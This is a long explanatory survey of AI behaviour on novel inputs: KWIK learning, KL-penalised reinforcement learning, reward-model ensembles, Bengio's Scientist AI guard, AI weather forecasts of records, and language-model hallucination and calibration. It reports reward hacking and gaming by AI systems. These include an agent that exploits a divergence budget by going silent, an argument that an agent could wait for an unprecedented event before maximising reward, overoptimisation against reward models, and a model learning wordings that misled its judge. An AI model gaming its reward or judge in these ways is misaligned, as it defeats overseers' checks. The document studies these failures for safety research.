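Cohen and Hutter's result does not give the number of times the agent will call its mentor. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) measures success by the number of such requests for help. For each input, a "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner must either give an answer or say "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. With high probability, all the answers it gives must be accurate to within a set tolerance. There must also be a limit on the number of times it says "I don't know", even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

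The simplest method keeps every rule that fits the examples so far. It answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The correct answer then eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with N possible rules and no noise outputs "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. For the shape and colour rules, the limit is one, and the learner reaches it on the first white bus.

A KWIK learner can also extrapolate a long way. If the answer is a weighted sum of two features, examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine the answer at (100, 300) exactly. The learner's caution depends on whether the remaining rules disagree, not on distance from the data in itself. The guarantee fails if the true rule is not on the list, because the remaining rules can then agree on a wrong answer.

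A learner that must never guess can end up abstaining many times to avoid one mistake. Suppose one of 1,000 codes opens a lock, and the learner has to predict whether each code will work. A learner that always predicts failure makes only one mistake, while a KWIK learner may have to output "I don't know" 999 times. Abstaining that often is worthwhile if a single mistake would be a disaster, but not if it would only waste a few seconds.

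### Staying close to what people would do

Developers of language models commonly use a less demanding safeguard. They first train a base model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and the base model. The penalty is meant to keep the new model from doing anything people would not do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty gives weak protection in novel situations.

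Part of the problem is that the divergence is asymmetric. Training ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever people do, but not that it gives zero probability to what people would never do. Suppose the imitator is unsure about an action that people never take and gives it a 1% chance. A new model that matches the imitator exactly, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people.

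The main theorem uses an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable way a person might behave and favours short programs. Each program has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then starts to maximise reward. The twin needs only a few extra instructions to recognise the event and search for a good plan. If these take 30 bits, the twins together have at least about 2⁻³⁰ of the imitator's weight, and the data cannot reduce this share before the event. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore incurs a total penalty of about 30 bits (21 nats, using natural logarithms), however many actions follow.

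More training data hardly helps. With more data, the agent needs more bits to describe the simplest event that has yet to happen, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this number grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also looked for the effect in a real model. In a simulated conversation, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and it had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and a separate sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, because after them Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

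A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that the teacher kept silent in even that share of the conversations in its training data. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the unmodified model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an agent needs only a small budget to redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not test whether the most rewarding plans are usually simple, which the theorem also requires.

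Their proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the lowest values are 0.6 and 0.1. The imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. As long as the true model of the person is in the plausible set, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced the imitator and proved that its total divergence from the person over t actions grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per action shrinks. But the constant is large. With two possible actions, a prior of 0.01 and the cut-off of 0.0005 from above, the bound on the average falls below one nat only after about 50 trillion actions.

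### Several reward models, several goals

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model. An ensemble is the obvious substitute, and researchers have tried ensembles of reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. A language model optimised hard against a single reward model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates, an effect called overoptimisation.

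Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models with different random seeds. They scored each answer either by its lowest rating or by its average rating minus a penalty for disagreement. If five models rate one answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5, the first has the higher average (6.6 against 5.8), but the lowest-rating rule selects the second. When the language model generated many answers and kept the best-rated one, these cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the result by up to 70%, as judged by a larger reward model that stood in for people. Under reinforcement learning, they worked best when combined with a small divergence penalty.

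Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models did better than a single reward model, and that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some errors remained because every member made them. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

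Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded the company Aligned AI, has worked on producing those possibilities deliberately. His approach, concept extrapolation, concerns goals that are clear in training but ambiguous afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. The rewards fitted the goal of reaching the end equally well, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

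A system that uses concept extrapolation first detects that its goal has become ambiguous. It then constructs several goals that fit the old rewards but differ in the new setting, much as two networks can learn the shape and colour rules when training rewards disagreement. Finally, it asks a person which goal is right or acts to satisfy several of them, for example by collecting the coin and then running to the end. Armstrong and colleagues (2023) reported that their agent solved the moved-coin problem without any new reward information. This is an easy case because there are two candidate goals and they are easy to combine. The method offers no protection if the intended goal is missing from the candidates, and some goals conflict too much for one plan to satisfy them all.

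### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the work on the harm bound, included this kind of guard for other AI systems in a larger 2025 proposal called Scientist AI. The proposed system generates theories to explain its data and answers questions by averaging their predictions, without pursuing goals of its own. If only one of two equally good theories predicts harm, the average is about half that theory's estimate, whereas a system trained in the ordinary way might settle on the other theory and treat the action as safe.

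Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a more formal case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design is meant to predict what is true instead of what people would say, so it records most of its sources as claims, such as "this author wrote X in 2025", and treats the truth of X as a separate unknown. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guard then withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. On this scale, an increase in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% counts almost the same as an increase from one in a million to two in a million.

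The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would let serious harm through the guard:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. They do not measure either number.

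The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. It defines danger by the Bayesian posterior, and the paper leaves open whether the data are enough for that posterior to reflect the relevant hazards, which is the main question for novel inputs. The case also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guard, which conflicts with the argument about malign priors. The 2025 proposal's reply is that a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits, and that ten of them reduce its prior about a thousandfold. Xu had already disputed a similar claim about the Solomonoff prior, arguing that misleading behaviour needs no extra code.

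Averaging also brings back the problem of the ten theories, where the other theories outweigh a correct warning. The 2025 proposal would block an action if any sufficiently plausible reading of the safety rules forbids it, which is closer to the worst-case rule. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the guard a set of harm probabilities and using the highest. The guard could then release the answer, withhold it, or defer the decision.

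### What caution costs

All these methods need the truth, or something close to it, among their hypotheses. If all of a guard's theories predict that an action is safe, the guard will allow it, however low the cut-off. A false theory above the cut-off can also keep the guard safe, provided it predicts at least as much harm as the true one. Cohen and Hutter include every computable world-model, which makes it very likely that the true one is among them but spreads the prior thinly. If the true model has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a 95% guarantee requires a cut-off of about 4 × 10⁻³², and for almost any action, some theory above that level will predict disaster.

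This is how a safety guarantee can leave a system unable to act. One response is to have a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour first. The demonstrations raise the weight of the true theory, and the designer can treat the resulting posterior as a new prior with a higher cut-off. This works for the kinds of situation that the mentor encounters. However, theories that agreed throughout the demonstrations keep the same relative weights, and they can still disagree in a new kind of situation.

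Computation is a further obstacle. Finding every theory above a low cut-off is much harder than estimating an average, because any overlooked theory may be the one that predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to search for cautious theories quickly, but they acknowledge that those networks will make errors that an agent might learn to exploit.

Asking for help is difficult when many systems meet the same novelty at once. Suppose volcanic ash falls on a region with 100,000 self-driving cars, and each sends an operator a question that takes two minutes to answer. Fifty operators would need about 67 hours to answer them all. The cars could share what they learn, so that one answer serves every car and the KWIK limit applies to the fleet as a whole. But the first questions would arrive at almost the same moment, before anyone had answered. Until an answer arrives, each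 car needs a safe default. Stopping is usually safe for one car, but may not be safe when every car on a motorway does it.

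## Evidence from weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Weather forecasting is an unusually good test of extrapolation because the warming climate keeps producing weather outside the range of past data, and researchers learn within days whether a forecast was right. An AI weather model is a neural network that uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, and repeating the step gives a forecast for days ahead. Most of these models learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The established alternative is a model that solves the equations of atmospheric motion, which still apply to weather outside the range of that data.

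### Scoring a forecast of a temperature

A temperature forecast can be a probability distribution over a continuous range of values. The usual proper score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and x is the temperature observed, then

CRPS(F,x) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

where 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is in degrees, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single value, it equals the absolute error.

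To concentrate on records, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, integrate only above a threshold u:

∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,  with u = r + ks

Here r is the previous record for that place and calendar month, s is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest values, and k sets how far beyond the record the scoring starts. For cold records, the integral covers values below the threshold instead.

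Suppose the record is 40 °C. The table gives the threshold score at k = 0 for two forecasts, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Forecast | If 43 °C occurs | If 38 °C occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Mean of 38 °C | 2.98 | 0.00 |

If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters benefit from predicting one every time. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). For example, if one day in ten reaches 43 °C and the others reach 38 °C, a forecaster who always issues the hot forecast has a worse average score (0.68) than one who always issues the mild forecast (0.30). But anyone who looked only at the record days would prefer the hot forecast.

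### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

The most controlled test of extrapolation is to remove extreme events from the training data and see whether the model can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with a model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed every training sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the training data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the hurricane scale. For comparison, they trained other copies on a set the same size as the reduced one that kept the strong cyclones. They tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5.

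Copies trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. Copies trained without them forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. Sun and colleagues ran five such copies from 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm, and none of the 5,100 forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed. The spread of the forecasts therefore did not reveal the problem. The usual tests did not reveal it either, because these copies were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather.

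The results were better when the researchers removed only one ocean's strong cyclones from the training data. Copies trained without strong cyclones from either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as copies trained on the full dataset. Examples of low pressure alone were not enough for the model to learn to forecast strong tropical cyclones. The training set with none of these cyclones still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but those storms develop through a different physical process.

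An event can be unprecedented in one place and still be familiar to a model trained on the whole world. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because they had learned from similar events elsewhere. Similarly, 40 °C was a record for Britain in July 2022 but would have been an ordinary summer temperature in many other countries.

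### Single-valued forecasts of records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, made the first systematic comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts on record-breaking weather. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four models give a single value for each place and time. The team found 162,751 heat records over land in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately, along with 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

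Over the whole year, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, but on record-breaking events HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. They expected AI models that output probabilities to have similar problems, because those models learn from the same data.

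### Why a perfect average looks too mild

The growing error does not by itself show a cap. Models trained to minimise squared error learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature follows a Gaussian with mean 38 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The ideal forecast is then 38 °C, and over many such days its errors cancel out. But about 16% of those days break the record. The table shows what happens if we check the forecast only on the hottest days.

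| Days included | Average temperature | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 41.9 °C | −3.9 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |

Every row uses the same forecast but a different selection of days. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove in general that, for a given state of knowledge, selecting outcomes above a threshold makes an ideal forecast of the average look too low, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. The ideal forecast would also predict no records on these days, although 16% of them break the record.

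HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, so it can break the record even when the average does not. This helps explain why it predicted a more realistic number of records, but not why it also had smaller errors on the record days. A random draw from the same Gaussian would also average 38 °C on those days, so its errors would be at least as large.

The choice of reference data is part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. This is common practice, but the two datasets often disagree. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and checked every model against both. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error in two-day forecasts of records identified in ERA5.

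| Records in 2020 | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against the analysis | GraphCast, against the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

Changing the reference reverses the ranking for heat, but HRES is better for wind with either reference, so the evidence that AI models underestimate records is stronger for wind than for temperature. But the reference may not explain all of the difference for heat. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, checking all of them against the operational analysis, and HRES still did better on records. It also did better than the operational GraphCast when they compared only cases where both models had predicted a record, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

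A forecast that is too mild can still be informative, because a user who knows that a model predicts 38 °C whenever 41 °C is likely can correct for it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same statistical correction to HRES and the three AI models, turning each single value into a probability distribution. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. The researchers fitted the correction to the same data they used for scoring, so the results show how much information the forecasts contained, but a user at the time could not have achieved the same scores.

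### AI ensembles and heat records

Newer AI models produce an ensemble of forecasts, so researchers can check the forecast probability of a record-breaking event. In October 2026, two groups compared such models with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on 2022 weather over land: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. The table shows how far their threshold scores fell below the physics-based ensemble's, as a range across the four models (lower scores are better).

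| Forecast | At the record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34–41% | 20–42% |

For heat, the AI forecasts' advantage grew as the threshold moved beyond the record. It should have shrunk if the forecasts could not predict values above it. But the evidence at the farthest threshold is limited, because only 28 combinations of place and time had heat that extreme, compared with 5,129 at the record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

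Much of the gain also came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat two standard deviations beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Two of the AI ensembles predicted it 2.2 and 2.5 times as often as it occurred, and the other two about two thirds as often. On the 28 cases themselves, three of the four AI ensembles had worse threshold scores than the physics-based one. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it does not show that a model can forecast unprecedented heat when it occurs.

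Cold records are better evidence of extrapolation. In the 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record, all four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 had an average threshold score of 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble.

The learned ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, GenCast-mini scored 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at the record and 37% worse at the far threshold. The other three learned ensembles beat the physics-based one at two days, but by ten days only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage at the far threshold. The choice of reference data again affected the results. When scored against the operational analysis, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based one on heat at the record itself, though mostly better farther beyond it.

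Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached a similar conclusion about heat, using a finer grid and the operational analysis as their main reference. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, the two models' Brier scores for whether a record would fall were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Their probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies, with 94% to 97% as many records occurring as they implied. Records occurred 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble implied. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the opposite error, but they used ERA5 and looked much farther beyond the record.

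Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the two AI ensembles. The temperature in London on 19 July 2022 exceeded all 50 physics-based forecasts, even those made 12 hours ahead. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. Its overall scores were also still worse than the AI models' scores.

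Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. When they used ERA5 as the reference, most of the AI advantage disappeared, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting records. They therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models again did better. However, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every member of the physics-based one. Some of these misses may have occurred because a grid cell averages out local peaks. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but show that such limits do not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

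### Cyclone tracks and wind speeds

The division between what AI ensembles forecast well and badly is clearer for tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) studied 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025, and scored each ensemble by the probability density it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, scored better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, and the operational GenCast did so for 78%. But both AI models underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis on average.

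Good tracks are only weak evidence of extrapolation because, as Sun and colleagues point out, large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are not rare. The models may underestimate peak winds partly because of their training data. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the AI models' storms resembled ERA5's in strength even though developers had later trained both models on the operational analysis. If ERA5 contributes to the error, more ERA5 data would not correct it.

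The AI models learned how wind and pressure are related. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues also found mismatches between the ensembles' spread and their forecast errors. They chose storms known to have occurred, so the test does not measure false alarms.

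### Where the spread comes from

In a physics-based ensemble, tiny differences in starting conditions grow quickly (the butterfly effect). Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack this growth and traced its absence to training data that leave out small, fast motions. When they ran a version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward one hour at a time instead of 24, something like the butterfly effect appeared, but useful forecasts extended only 2.0 days ahead instead of 9.3.

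An ensemble made only by slightly disturbing an AI model's starting conditions could be too narrow. Newer AI ensembles add randomness in other ways: GenCast draws samples from a diffusion model, WeatherNext 2 combines separately trained networks with learned random changes, and U-Cast uses dropout and a deep ensemble. Their spread depends on what they learned from past weather, so the main reason to trust it beyond the historical record is that their forecast probabilities have matched what happened.

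### Local records and new kinds of weather

Both comparisons of AI ensembles on heat define records separately for each place, so they do not show how the ensembles would handle weather that appears nowhere in the training set. To test that, researchers would have to remove extremes from the training data and retrain the models, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tests whether StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms, can produce storms more extreme than any it trained on, which remains an open question for data-driven models. Before training, the researchers removed the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the first rainfall from each removed storm, along with a setting for extreme storms, and generated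 32 versions of each. Even a model that could generate such storms might not be able to forecast them, because the researchers chose the extreme setting themselves, and a forecaster would not know in advance that an extreme storm was coming.

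## How confident language models are on unfamiliar questions

Someone who asks a language model an obscure question may never learn whether the answer was right, so they have to rely on the confidence the model expresses.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text taken from much of the internet. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on example answers and with reinforcement learning. Because the model has trained on so much text, it rarely meets wording unlike anything it has seen, so unfamiliar questions are mostly unfamiliar in content. A question may concern a fact that appears once in the training text or never, or an event that happened after the developers collected the text. Some questions have no answer that anyone could work out from text, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A task may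 also be of a kind that never came up in fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, note that models tend to produce nonsense on unfamiliar kinds of task, but plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, when they lack a fact.

A question about an obscure person's birthday looks much like one about a famous person's, so its wording gives little sign that a model may not know the answer. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model was more often right on questions whose wording it found more probable. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.55 on factual questions, 0.47 on code and 0.32 on mathematics, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing at random.

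### Three sources of confidence

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Free-form answers are harder because the probability of an answer is split between phrasings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a low probability may reflect unusual phrasing. To get around this, a measure called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True". These methods all need token probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold.

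Measuring agreement between samples requires only the model's answers. If a model gives the same answer in 7 of 10 attempts, its confidence is 0.7. As with an ensemble, this method cannot detect a mistake that every sample shares. It also uses many tokens, about 9,500 per mathematics problem in tests by Li and colleagues.

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. But the model generates that number like any other text, and ordinary training does not tie it to how often the model is right. A small model in the same tests solved 14% of the mathematics problems, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77.

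### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model can make false statements even if its training text contains none. Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let s be the share of training statements about such facts that appear exactly once. Then, with high probability,

error rate ≥ s − δ − small terms

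where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is as an imitator of its source. The small terms shrink as the data grow and as the number of possible wrong answers rises.

The share s is the Good–Turing estimate of how often a new statement from the source will give a fact that is missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to produce statements that are missing from the training data about as often as the source does. It has no information about which ones are true, so nearly all of them will be false. Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them appear only once. About 20% of new statements from the source will then concern people whose birthdays are not in the training set, and the model will guess the right date about once in 365 times. Its error rate is close to 20% with δ = 0, and the bound is a little under 15% with δ = 0.05.

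"Calibrated" here describes the model's probabilities for text. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but the date it prints will probably be wrong, and the text won't show that it is a guess. The token probability of 0.3% would show this, but most users never see it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument by comparing writing a true statement with recognising one. A classifier that cannot tell true statements from false ones is wrong half the time on an equal mix of the two. A model that has the same difficulty but must generate a statement picks one of the many false ones nearly every time. In general, the rate at which a model generates false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus similar correction terms.

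Under the bound, a model can still avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by repeating only sentences it has memorised. Both make δ large, because the model then doesn't write like its source. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The theorem covers pretraining, which pushes δ towards zero, but developers can raise δ afterwards by teaching the model to abstain. The theorem also covers only facts that cannot be inferred from others, and questions that arise as often as they do in the training text. It doesn't apply to a model that can look up a birthday, and a model whose users ask mostly about obscure people could have an error rate much higher than s.

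### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could remove these errors but doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers test models. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions and would guess the other 40 correctly a quarter of the time. It scores 70 on average if it guesses, compared with 60 if it abstains, so a developer who selects for accuracy will choose a model that guesses. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that four of the best-known tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for abstaining.

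Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring answers by the abstention rule from the first section, with a penalty of c = t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the abstainer still scores 60. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends adding such thresholds to tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would not stop the existing tests from rewarding guesses.

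Accuracy and willingness to guess vary separately. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered incorrectly instead of declining. The website Live in the Future lists May 2026 rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly, answered about 37% incorrectly and declined about 6%. All three companies have since released newer models.

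The argument about incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for answering rather than abstaining, without separating them by experiment. Ravikumar supports changing the tests but does not expect that to be enough. He cites Bastounis and colleagues, who proved that any system that reasons consistently and always answers must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. He does not claim that current models meet the theorem's conditions.

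### Where the default answer comes from

When a model lacks a fact, something still has to determine what it writes. Kang and colleagues proposed that the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning do. On a familiar example, the pretrained model already links the question to its answer, and fine-tuning strengthens the link. On an unfamiliar one there is no link to strengthen, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do is a blind guess:

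P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and L is the loss. An ordinary network far from its data drifts towards a similar constant, but that constant reflects its whole training set.

To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They rated a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave its correct answer a low probability. The first copy's training data had correct answers spread evenly over A to D. The second copy's data had the same familiar questions, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50%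 for B and 50% for C.

They then used trivia questions with free-form answers. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model was trained to give that reply just as often, but to randomly chosen questions. It abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so training has to pair "I don't know" with the questions the model cannot answer.

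Changing the reward in reinforcement learning had the same effect. With +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four letters averages −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when abstaining scored 0. The results are strong evidence for the mechanism because only the treatment of unfamiliar examples changed, though the experiments used one fairly small model.

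*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses signs of the model's own doubt, rather than an answer key, to choose which training questions to relabel as abstentions. On 700 test questions, the study detected no difference in hallucination between this method and one that chose questions using the correct answers. The trained models replaced about seven wrong answers with abstentions for every correct answer they lost. Giving the doubtful questions more weight in training, without relabelling them, did not reduce hallucination.

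Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a commercial open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, which at first almost never abstained. The company fine-tuned it on the model's own responses, two thirds of them abstentions, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 50%. An earlier five-level reward, which scored hedged answers separately, failed because the model learned wordings that misled the judge.

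Longer reasoning made the model more likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the questions it declined at low effort. After reinforcement learning, that figure was 12%. The training taught the model no new facts, and the improvement came from fewer wrong answers.

### What post-training does to calibration

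Much post-training worsens calibration. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four open models. In all four, training on preferences between answers, from people or other models, made the model more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The gap between the probability the model gave its chosen letter and its accuracy grew by 9 percentage points on average, with almost no change in accuracy. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference, so this stage seems to have exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them.

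Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can also make stated confidence worse. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (*CALIBER*, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.25 to 0.40. Ravikumar also cites AbstentionBench, which found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining when they should, though that figure averages only two pairs of models.

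### Paying for honest percentages

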